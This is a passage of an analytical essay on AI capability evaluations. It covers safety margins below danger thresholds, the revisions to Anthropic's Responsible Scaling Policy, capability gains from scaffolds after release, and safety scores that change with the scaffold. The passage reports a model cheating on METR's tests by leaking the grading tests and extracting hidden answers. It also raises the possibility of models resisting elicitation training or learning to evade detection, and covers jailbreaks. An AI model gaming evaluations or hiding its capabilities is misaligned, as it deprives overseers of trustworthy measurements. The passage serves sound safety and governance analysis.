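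This ambiguity matters less for a release decision than for an investigation of the model's motives. If one demonstration raises a score sharply, an attacker with the weights can get the higher score just as easily, whatever the reason for the lower one. The evidence has a more serious gap, because researchers installed all these locks with a modest amount of training, which may make them easier to undo than a habit that a model acquired over its whole development. A capable model might also resist the training used to bring out its abilities, by avoiding the successes that reinforcement learning would reward.

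## Safety margins for capability that testing did not reveal

A developer that expects its tests to miss something can leave a safety margin by introducing stronger safeguards while a model's score is still some distance below the capability threshold. Davidson and colleagues recommend this. METR's 2024 example evaluation protocol also suggests a margin, to allow for further work by the developer before the next evaluation and for enhancements by "malicious or reckless external actors", particularly if someone steals the weights.

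### How long a margin lasts

A safety margin has to cover both the capability that the test missed and the capability the model gains before the developer tests it again. These two amounts are easier to compare in orders of magnitude of training compute.

- m is the margin, the extra training compute that would take a model from its tested capability to the threshold.
- d is the test-date shortfall.
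- g is the growth that new enhancements bring each year.
- T is the time until the next test, in years.

The margin is wide enough if

d + gT ≤ m

A safety margin of m below the threshold runs out after (m − d)/g years, where d is the capability that testing missed and g is the capability gained per year after the test. If d is larger than m, the model was already over the threshold on the day of the test.

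Anthropic adopted a sixfold margin in 2023, which is about 0.78 orders of magnitude. If the testers missed nothing and enhancements add 1 order of magnitude a year, a margin of that size lasts about nine months.

| Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Sixfold margin, no shortfall | Sixfold margin, twofold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 9 months | just under 6 months |
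| 1.6 | 6 months | 4 months |

The arithmetic is illustrative, because the three rates are weakly supported estimates from Lifland and colleagues. But the table shows how much a small shortfall matters. A developer that tested once a year and missed a factor of 2 would need a margin of about 8, 20 or 80, depending on the rate.

METR's experiment with GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how large a shortfall might be. Post-training added 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, or roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points from METR's scaffolds are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. At the top of the uncertainty range, 16 points, the factor would be about 4. METR said it had worked harder on its GPT-4 agents than on its GPT-3.5 ones, which may have exaggerated the difference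 between the models. If so, the true factor is higher.

On the same assumptions, someone who tested GPT-4 straight after pre-training would have missed a factor of 10, more than the sixfold margin. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it.

METR's scaffolds also covered about a year of its own progress, so the factor of 2 can instead serve as an estimate of annual growth. At that rate, 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, a sixfold margin would last two and a half years. This rate is probably too slow, since it leaves out other teams' inventions and fine-tuning with full access to the weights. A rate of 1 order of magnitude a year may be too fast for a single fixed model. Nobody has good enough data to tell whether the margin would last nine months or thirty.

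An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training is about 10, and that gain arrived within months. A sixfold margin would not have covered that technique for anyone able to apply it, even if nothing else had improved all year. A cautious developer should therefore set gT to the largest growth that is plausible before the next test, which may be well above the average.

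T should include the time the developer needs to finish the next test, reach a decision and get the new safeguards working, because the danger continues until then. If growth is 1 order of magnitude a year, each extra month multiplies the required margin by about 1.2. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them after a later test, so the margin has to cover all the growth that will ever matter.

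### Units for a margin

The inequality expresses the margin as an amount of compute, which is easy to calculate with but hard to measure. Companies have used several other units.

| Unit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Safeguards start at a sixth of the level that would be dangerous | Nobody knows where the dangerous level is |
| Months of progress | Room for the enhancements expected in the next six months | Six months can bring very little or a great deal |
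| Pass marks | One success in ten tries counts as a pass | Nobody can convert the mark into compute or time |
| Easier tasks | Tests use a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one | The distance between the two is unknown |
| Expert judgement | The model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold | Outsiders can't check it |

Anthropic's (2023) first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques. Anthropic planned to track this through measures such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text, which a developer can follow during training. But the developer has no model at the threshold to measure, so it has to extrapolate from weaker models to place the threshold on the same scale.

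The extrapolation can greatly change the score at which a developer should act. The invented developer from earlier had a threshold of 60 solved hacking tasks out of 100. If ten times the compute adds 15 tasks, a sixfold margin is worth about 12 tasks, and the developer should act at 48. If ten times the compute adds 40 tasks, the same margin is worth about 31, and the developer should act at 29. A model that solves 40 tasks would be below the first of these lower thresholds but well above the second.

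Pass marks avoid the extrapolation but leave the size of the margin unknown. Anthropic used them in 2023 to test for early signs that a model could copy itself to other computers and survive there. The tasks were simpler steps towards that ability, and each would take a human expert about two to eight hours. The five provisional examples included exploiting a flawed database and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-weight model. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without much trouble. It treated the warning level as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks, a threshold it chose to build in its safety buffer.

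Anthropic also included some safety margin in its cost limit. It allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly what it would pay an expert for eight hours, and said it should raise this budget to account for known improvements it had not yet implemented.

Ten tries per task give a noisy result. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries has only a 65% chance of passing a task by succeeding at least once in ten. If it has that success rate on all five tasks, it has about a 77% chance of passing the required three, so it would fall short in nearly one test in four. More tries would reduce this error without changing the rule's purpose.

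The margin a pass mark provides also depends on the attacker. A 10% pass mark leaves hardly any margin against someone who can recognise success and try again, because at a 10% success rate, seven tries give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's pass marks as a practical way to build in a safety margin. They suggest that a developer can lower either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model has to pass. Both changes make the test more cautious, but developers can't tell from either whether the margin is twofold or a hundredfold.

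Expert judgement can take account of evidence that doesn't fit on any scale, such as why an agent failed, but it is also the hardest to verify. OpenAI did not disclose its internal thresholds for High capability during METR's review of gpt-oss, so no outsider could work out how far below them the model was. With Astra, OpenAI used judgement cautiously. It announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, which in effect put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe.

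### How Anthropic's sixfold buffer disappeared

Anthropic's policy is a useful record because the company has published each version along with its reasons for changing it. Anthropic introduced the sixfold buffer mainly because training continues while tests are run, so a developer who intended to stop before a model became dangerous might stop too late. It therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to make the tests trigger about sixfold below the level of concern.

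That left less room for later enhancements than the sixfold figure suggests. If a model tested just below the trigger and Anthropic then trained it with almost four times the effective compute before the next test, the remaining margin would be about 6/4, or 1.5. At 1 order of magnitude a year, enhancements would use up that margin in about two months, but Anthropic had scheduled its regular check for new enhancements every three months. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic's definition of effective compute already includes some gains from fine-tuning, but training between tests still reduces the margin left for enhancements.

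The policy dealt separately with the shortfall in measured capability at the time of testing. It counted a model as dangerous if the model already had the relevant abilities or could gain them through extra post-training costing less than 1% of its total training cost. This covered the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time but not those yet to be invented, and Anthropic acknowledged that their effect was hard to estimate. Anthropic suggested that higher levels of danger might require a more conservative buffer because of how fast such techniques were being developed.

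Anthropic also planned what to do if it discovered that it had underestimated a released model. It would stop supplying the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. It expected that the buffer would save it from having to withdraw the model in most cases. A margin can therefore give a developer time to respond even when it fails to prevent the mistake.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had been unable to carry out this part fully. The tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic could not confidently predict the buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought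 the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, though it had been uncertain about both m and d in the inequality.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), issued at the same time, dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance. According to the changelog, specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance, since these might miss new risks or be too cautious.

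Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", rather than apply a numerical margin. It defined widely accessible techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or extensive custom infrastructure. Its testers had to try the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use. They also had to informally forecast how much better the model would perform by the next full round of tests.

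Anthropic explained in a footnote that this left a margin in case someone stole the model in the following months or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. It used calendar time to measure how enhancements accumulated because it had no better metric, and it conceded that their future effects were very hard to estimate.

This version was clearer than its predecessor about what the margin should cover, including who might improve the model, which techniques they could use and over what period. It also set a useful default, requiring Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if the company could not make the required case. But careful readers could still disagree about whether the same results showed a model to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold. The word "surprising" was also open to interpretation. Reasoning training surprised many people, and a margin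 that excludes surprises leaves out some of the largest gains.

In early 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying only on the model's distance from the threshold.

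Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no numerical safety margin and no pass mark for test tasks. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, with its reasoning about the models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards.

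The few numbers that remain define thresholds. For example, one threshold for automated research applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The factor of five helps define the dangerous level, but it does not require Anthropic to stay any distance below that level.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the rewrite by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points apply to the sixfold buffer. Anthropic could not measure it, so removing it made the policy more accurate. But the figure gave outsiders something definite to ask about, and when asked, Anthropic admitted that its tests did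 not establish the buffer. It would be easier to hold a company to an informal forecast if it published the forecast before the next test and the result afterwards.

### Gains that differ between tasks

A safety margin measured in compute relies on the weak assumption that what holds for models in general also holds for the dangerous task. Davidson and colleagues point out that a calculator improves arithmetic and little else. An enhancement that narrow can be more dangerous than a general measure would suggest. They cite a system that connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, and note that developers could train verifiers on instructions for biological experiments. Either might greatly increase what a model could do in one field without changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

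Lifland and colleagues suggest that enhancements may help most with tasks language models do badly, such as those requiring advanced expertise or planning over long periods, and less with tasks they already do well, such as translation and summarising. A serious attack may well require both expertise and long planning. If so, a growth rate averaged over ordinary tasks would underestimate growth on the tasks that matter most in a threat assessment.

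The obvious remedy is to measure the margin on those tasks. In 2024 Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted set of tests related to its thresholds, such as tests of coding and science, though it called this an open research question. Lifland and colleagues prefer raw benchmark scores, but these would require separate margins for biology, hacking and every other threat, in units that can't be compared.

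Setting a separate margin for each kind of task seems worth the added difficulty. Scores on AISI's hacking tests kept rising with larger budgets, while scores on medical conversations hardly moved, so a single margin would be too small for hacking or needlessly large for the conversations. Separate margins require tests of dangerous tasks that are hard enough to show improvement, and developers have had trouble making such tests harder as fast as their models improve.

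### Abilities that appear abruptly

Margins work best when capability rises gradually, because a model then spends some time between the warning level and the threshold. A model that goes from failure to success in one step could skip that range.

Some of these jumps come from how testers score results. Suppose an agent must complete all ten steps of an attack, with the same independent chance of success at each.

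| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A tester who records only completed attacks sees almost no progress until the agent is fairly good at every step, and then sees rapid progress. Testing the steps separately would have shown steady improvement all along. A low pass mark also gives some warning before the attack becomes dependable, because one success in ten corresponds here to about 80% reliability per step.

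Other jumps are real. Lifland and colleagues argue that some enhancements provide abilities that no ordinary increase in compute could replace. For example, they say a much stronger model without internet access would probably still do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting on the internet. No reasonable compute margin covers a missing tool of that kind, so the tester has to supply it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating models with the best enhancements available.

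An enhancement that failed on last year's model may succeed on this year's stronger one. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, but larger ones succeeded. A developer therefore can't assume that its earlier tests have ruled a technique out.

In 2024 Anthropic thought that lacking a measured buffer posed minimal risk because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. That smooth trend came from training larger models, but people can invalidate an old assessment by enhancing the same model it covered. The evidence on such enhancements is less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by at least 36 points when testers changed only the scaffold.

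A developer can account for the known sources of sudden gains by testing with good memory, search tools, code execution and generous budgets. It can also widen the margin to cover gains as large as past ones, such as the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training. Any margin beyond that, however large, is based on a guess about future inventions rather than on measurement.

### What a wide margin costs

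Developers have a reason to limit the safety margin, because a wide one would restrict many models that never become dangerous, and restrictions on a model also affect people who want to use it for medicine, software security or research.

A developer can estimate the delay from the growth rate of effective compute. Anthropic's 2026 policy explains one of its thresholds with an example in which training compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, new models would reach a sixfold warning line about ten months before the threshold itself. A hundredfold margin would bring the safeguards forward by about two years. These figures depend on the example's growth rate, but they show why a developer might accept a sixfold margin and refuse a hundredfold one.

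Under the 2023 policy, if a model triggered the warning and the next level of security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training while it investigated. It could build new tests if it found that the old ones had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than sixfold. This was a sensible way to correct a false alarm, but it meant that Anthropic, which had a financial interest in resuming training, would judge whether the alarm was false, using a buffer it later admitted it could not measure.

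A warning can trigger more testing instead of immediate restrictions. Anthropic's early policy allowed for staged tests, in which a model would first take a quick multiple-choice test and face a more thorough evaluation only if it did well. In 2024 the company turned its threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not require the safeguards themselves. This makes a wide safety margin much more practical, because a false alarm leads to extra testing instead of blocking a product launch.

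Testing models on easier tasks can also provide a safety margin. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could rule out dangerous levels of automated AI research by showing that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. As long as models failed these tasks, Anthropic did not have to estimate how far they were from the dangerous level. Once models could do the tasks, the company had to make the more difficult assessment that it described in 2026 as subjective.

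METR (2024) also tried to avoid excessive caution. It designed its example protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Testers who have several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds should use the one that performs best. This reduces the shortfall, so a narrower margin is enough. In the earlier table, eliminating a twofold shortfall extended the time a sixfold margin lasts from just under six months to nine at the middle rate. Doubling the margin to twelvefold without reducing the shortfall would give the same extension, but it would restrict more harmless models.

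Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer can narrow the margin further if it monitors how people use a hosted model and can intervene, for example by limiting how often someone can call the model or turning off a feature that has made a dangerous enhancement possible. This reduces g for the users the developer can see, but not for anyone with stolen or published weights. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore also have strong reasons to believe nobody will get hold of the weights.

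### When a model has crossed the threshold

A margin below a capability threshold is no longer useful once a model has passed the threshold. Safety then depends on whether refusals, misuse detectors, access rules and security keep dangerous help away from people who would abuse it. This is already normal for some threats, such as cyberattacks aided by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons. The policy does not depend on showing that each new model is too weak to need those protections.

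A model with stronger safeguards may still need a margin below the next threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy required that whenever it moved a model to stronger safeguards, it test whether the model was sufficiently far below the level that would require even stronger ones. Anthropic had not yet fully defined that level, so it could not measure the distance exactly. OpenAI faced a similar question when it placed the GPT-5.6 models below Critical. A company cannot make this kind of argument about a model that is past every threshold the company has defined.

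Capability limits also matter when a danger is only beginning to look plausible. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, an early argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage may rely heavily on what the systems can't do. As those limits become harder to show, the company expects to need other evidence, such as restrictions on the systems' access, monitoring, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

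Safeguards also need a margin, because testers can miss ways around them and attackers can invent new ones later. Anthropic has stated a goal of making its own staff better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That would be a margin in search effort, but it has no agreed unit. It is also open to the same objection as a capability margin, because the most skilled attackers may not take part in a bounty programme.

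Open-weight models usually have no such second line of defence. Anthropic warned in both 2023 and 2024 that safeguards might be difficult or impossible to maintain if it released a model's weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without monitoring. A developer that publishes weights therefore depends almost entirely on the gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, and it needs a wider margin than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

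## Whether a single assessment before release can stay valid

A safety margin gives a developer time, but that time is useful only if the developer tests the model again and can still change the release. The case against relying on one assessment before release has four premises:

1. The decision to release relies on the model's capability staying below a threshold for as long as people use the model.
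2. Reachable capability rises after release.
3. Testers cannot set an upper limit on that rise in advance.
4. If capability crosses the threshold, nobody can correct the release in time to prevent serious harm.

If all four premises are true, a developer can test a model accurately, release it in good faith and still contribute to a disaster that it could neither foresee nor stop. The test shows that R(t0) is below the threshold, but the decision to release requires R(t) to stay below it at every later date. If any premise is false for a particular release, the conclusion doesn't follow, so the argument may apply to some models and not others.

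### Releases that rely on safeguards

Developers already justify some releases, such as the GPT-5.6 models, by safeguards rather than low capability. OpenAI treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It still relies on low capability for AI self-improvement, where it rates them below High. If a new scaffold made GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat better at hacking, OpenAI's reasons for releasing it would still hold unless the model reached Critical.

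This objection is a reason to revise the first premise more than to reject it. The premise should say that a release relies on low capability or effective safeguards for as long as people use the model. Pre-release tests of safeguards also become outdated, partly because a new scaffold can make a model refuse less often as well as perform better.

Testers could also object that they never promised lasting results. When the American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1, they called their work a partial assessment "at a particular point in time" and said that nobody should read it as a verdict on whether to release the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). That description was fair, but OpenAI released o1, and people could go on using it long after the test results were out of date.

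Thresholds can move too. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity refers to reasonably well-defended targets, and if defenders use AI to repair their software, an attack that works today may fail next year. A model could then improve without becoming more dangerous. Organisations that rarely update their software would benefit less from this than those with well-run networks. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is fixed, because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

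### A ceiling that nobody can locate

If a model's weights never change, the gains from better scaffolds should run out eventually. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examine how much reassurance this provides. They consider a coding agent that revises its own work in rounds. Suppose the quality of the work runs from 0 to 1, V0 is the quality of the first draft, B is the highest quality the agent can reach, and ηt is the expected gain from round t. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

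η1 + η2 + η3 + … ≤ B − V0

If the first draft passes 60% of its tests and the agent can reach at most 90%, all later rounds together can add at most 30 percentage points. The gain from each round must therefore eventually shrink towards zero.

This holds only while B stays fixed, and B may depend on the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **M1:** rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent is able to make, even though the weights stay the same.
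- **M2:** for any given weights there is a highest quality, V*, that the model cannot exceed in any scaffold it can construct.

The example given for M1 is an agent stuck on a software test that fails unpredictably. The agent writes a small script that isolates the problem and keeps it for later rounds, so it can check repairs it couldn't check before. If both assumptions hold, fixed weights guarantee an eventual ceiling at V*, but performance can still jump before reaching it each time a new scaffold raises B. Nobody has measured whether either assumption is true.

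Even if both are true, the ceiling is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model. Nobody knows where V* is, and it may be well above the capability threshold. The inequality also limits the total gain but not its timing, so a year of tiny improvements followed by a jump of 25 points would satisfy it. M2 covers only scaffolds that the model itself can build. After release, people also build scaffolds, sometimes with help from stronger models, and they may supply tools that the original model could never have made. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

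Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ran an experiment in which two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, used a small scaffold to try to repair 55 real software faults, with up to four rounds per run. In later rounds the agent received one of three kinds of feedback: nothing about its previous attempt, the previous repair, or the previous repair with a list of the tests that still failed. Each model tried each fault five times with each kind of feedback, for a total of 1,650 runs.

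| Average gain in the best score so far | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

A fixed ceiling is only one possible cause of this pattern. The agent couldn't improve on tasks it had already solved, and the remaining tasks were harder. The software also stopped each run at the first complete success. In a separate set of real programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next, as it had for programmers working before AI tools existed. Whatever the cause, the experiment couldn't test M1, because the agent had the same basic tools throughout.

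Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment to test the hypothesis that richer scaffolds let the same model solve more tasks. A researcher would try one fixed model in four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write new tools and keep them. The main measure would be the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If richer scaffolds don't raise that share, the hypothesis is wrong.

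The ARC-AGI-3 experiment with a searchable log came fairly close to this design. In it, GPT-5.5 did much better once it could run programs and write files. But an average score doesn't show whether the better scaffold let the model solve puzzles it couldn't solve before or only helped it succeed more often on puzzles it could already solve.

The claim that a model's reachable capability rises after release has reasonable support, though the size of the rise is uncertain. The same model often scores very differently in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software test SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But most such comparisons involve scaffolds from about the same time, and the few that follow one model over time found modest gains.

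### When a newer model makes the gain irrelevant

Even a large rise in a model's capabilities after release may add little danger if a better model is available by then. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Opus 4.5 in a minimal scaffold scored higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the best public one. Someone who can use the later model has little reason to spend months improving the earlier one. The added risk from an old model is the difference between what an attacker can do with the enhanced model and what the same attacker could do with the best alternative.

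This is a good objection when the attacker can use the alternative. Often the attacker can't, because the newest models have the strongest safeguards and are sometimes open to few users. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a time in June 2026. For a criminal, the relevant comparison is with the best model that will comply with the request, which may be an older open-weight model with its refusals removed. Enhancing that model raises the criminal's capability even if a hosted model has been far ahead for a year.

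An old model can also outperform newer ones in one narrow area. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got record results on selected problems by training gpt-oss-120b on each one, although stronger general models existed. People can also use a model privately on their own computers, where its developer can't see what they do with it.

The objection is also weaker when every developer uses it, because small risks add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Newer models therefore reduce the added risk mainly where they are equally accessible and someone has assessed their risk in absolute terms.

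### What METR could and could not establish about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) described testing before deployment as probably necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". METR was mostly concerned about theft of the weights and dangers inside companies before release, although people sometimes cite the work to support the argument about later enhancements. METR recommended earlier tests, better forecasts, stronger security and more disclosure, and it did not want developers to stop testing before release.

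METR's later work provides more direct evidence that testers can't set an upper limit on a model's capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with good access by the usual standards. OpenAI supplied the final model, its unedited reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

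The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate would be about right if the model cheated on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, but much too low if it could have solved them without cheating. METR adds that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats, so even on the day of the test, another scaffold might have produced a different estimate of the model's capability.

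METR still reached a conclusion. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI had to approve the text because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

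A defender of pre-release testing could argue that a developer doesn't need an exact measurement if the model is clearly far below the threshold. For small or old models, such as Lifland and colleagues' example of GPT-2, testers may well be able to rule out a dangerous rise in capability before release.

That works less well for a model near a threshold. METR's conclusion depended partly on progress following its usual trend, which a new method such as reasoning training can break. Testers also lack enough resources for this kind of judgement. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are straining evaluators just as models become harder to measure.

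Tests before release are also limited in what they can show about a model's intentions. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation can't determine whether that has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

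### Safety scores also change with the scaffold

A developer that can't limit future capability might hope that the model's good behaviour will carry over to new scaffolds. Gringras (2026) tested this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. Each model answered questions both directly and in three scaffolds. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and when to refuse a request.

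Two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and one that added a second call to criticise the first answer, each lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points on average. A third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It split each question into parts, sent them to separate calls of the model and combined the replies. The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the separate calls were answering a different kind of question. Gringras found that changing a question from multiple choice to free text could shift scores by 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different grading. Much of the apparent loss of safety under map-reduce may therefore be a change in what the test measures.

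The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in all the results, but developers still have reason to consider it, because a customer uses one model in one scaffold and an attacker can look for the worst combination.

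Studies of agents that must follow rules found similar differences. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in four scaffolds. The scaffold that completed the most tasks, 96.8%, complied with the rules in only 38.5% of cases, while a ReAct loop complied in 72.1%. The suggested explanation is that each agent in the more successful system attended to its own part of the job and none considered the whole security policy. If so, a new scaffold can raise capability and weaken safety at the same time, and testing either one in the old scaffold would miss the combined effect.

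*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules, using 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. The model qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of those tested when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Changing the scaffold had no detectable effect on deepseek-v4.1-flash's compliance. The evidence that models respond differently to scaffolds fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the changes in ranking are a reason for caution but not a firm result.

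*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests for more serious harms, which are closer to what a threat assessment covers. It gave coding agents 212 tasks that contained a hazard, such as a software package that secretly sends out passwords. Each task had a harmless twin, to distinguish careful agents from those that were unable to do the work. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the harmless twins but caused verified harm in 20.9% of the hazardous tasks that counted towards its score. Across 51 combinations of model and scaffold, the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, which were vulnerable in every scaffold.

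Scaffolding can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sent the same undisguised harmful requests to models directly and through scaffolds for scientific work. One scaffold raised the compliance rate by 70 percentage points, to 72%. Others made little difference or reduced it. A developer that tested refusals only in an ordinary chat could therefore badly misjudge how often an agent built on the same model would refuse.

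In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises the system. They imagine two medical services that use identical weights. One immediately answers a question about combining drugs, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone would give both services the same result.

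This shows that testers can't work out B exactly from M, but they might still be able to bound it by testing the model in the worst scaffold and context they can think of. Vishwarupe and colleagues provide some evidence that this is difficult. In 180 transcripts from three models, a prompt designed to help users check answers raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. Testers therefore can't assume that the worst scaffold for one model is the worst for every model. They also can't test scaffolds that people build later.

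### One discovery under three kinds of release

The remaining question is whether anyone can correct the release in time. Suppose that ten months after a model's release, a researcher publishes a scaffold that lets the model break into well-defended company networks without human help, which the developer's test had found it could not do. The table shows how the developer could respond.

| | Hosted model | Hosted model with a fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
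|---|---|---|---|
| Versions to deal with | Those the developer runs | Those, plus customers' private copies | An unknown number of copies elsewhere |
| Immediate response | Block the attack pattern, limit use or withdraw the model | The same, and suspend private copies | Warn defenders and stop distributing the weights |
| Likely cause of delay | Noticing the problem and deciding how far to go | Finding out which copies can carry out the attack | Waiting for others to repair their software |
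| What remains afterwards | Attack code and plans that the model has already produced | The same, plus training data that customers can use elsewhere | Working copies of the model, indefinitely |

Developers can correct a problem in time if they notice it, decide what to do and act before an attacker causes serious harm. With a hosted model, acting can take minutes, but noticing the problem is harder. The researcher in the example published the scaffold, but an attacker who had found it first would have kept quiet, and the developer would have had to spot the attacks among millions of ordinary requests.

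If the developer offers fine-tuning, the scaffold might work only with copies of the model that customers have trained on security tasks, and the developer may have thousands of private copies to check. Suspending all of them at once is safest but also stops legitimate work. Customers also keep their training examples and can use them to fine-tune another company's model.

The developer of an open-weight model can still help defenders, and other people may find and repair the same weaknesses, so harm isn't inevitable. Worst-case fine-tuning before release also gives the developer better information for the original decision. But it can't cover a method that someone invents ten months later, and by then the developer can't correct its mistake.

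Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR points out that this ends misuse by outside customers, but someone could still steal the weights.

### How Anthropic's models went offline and came back

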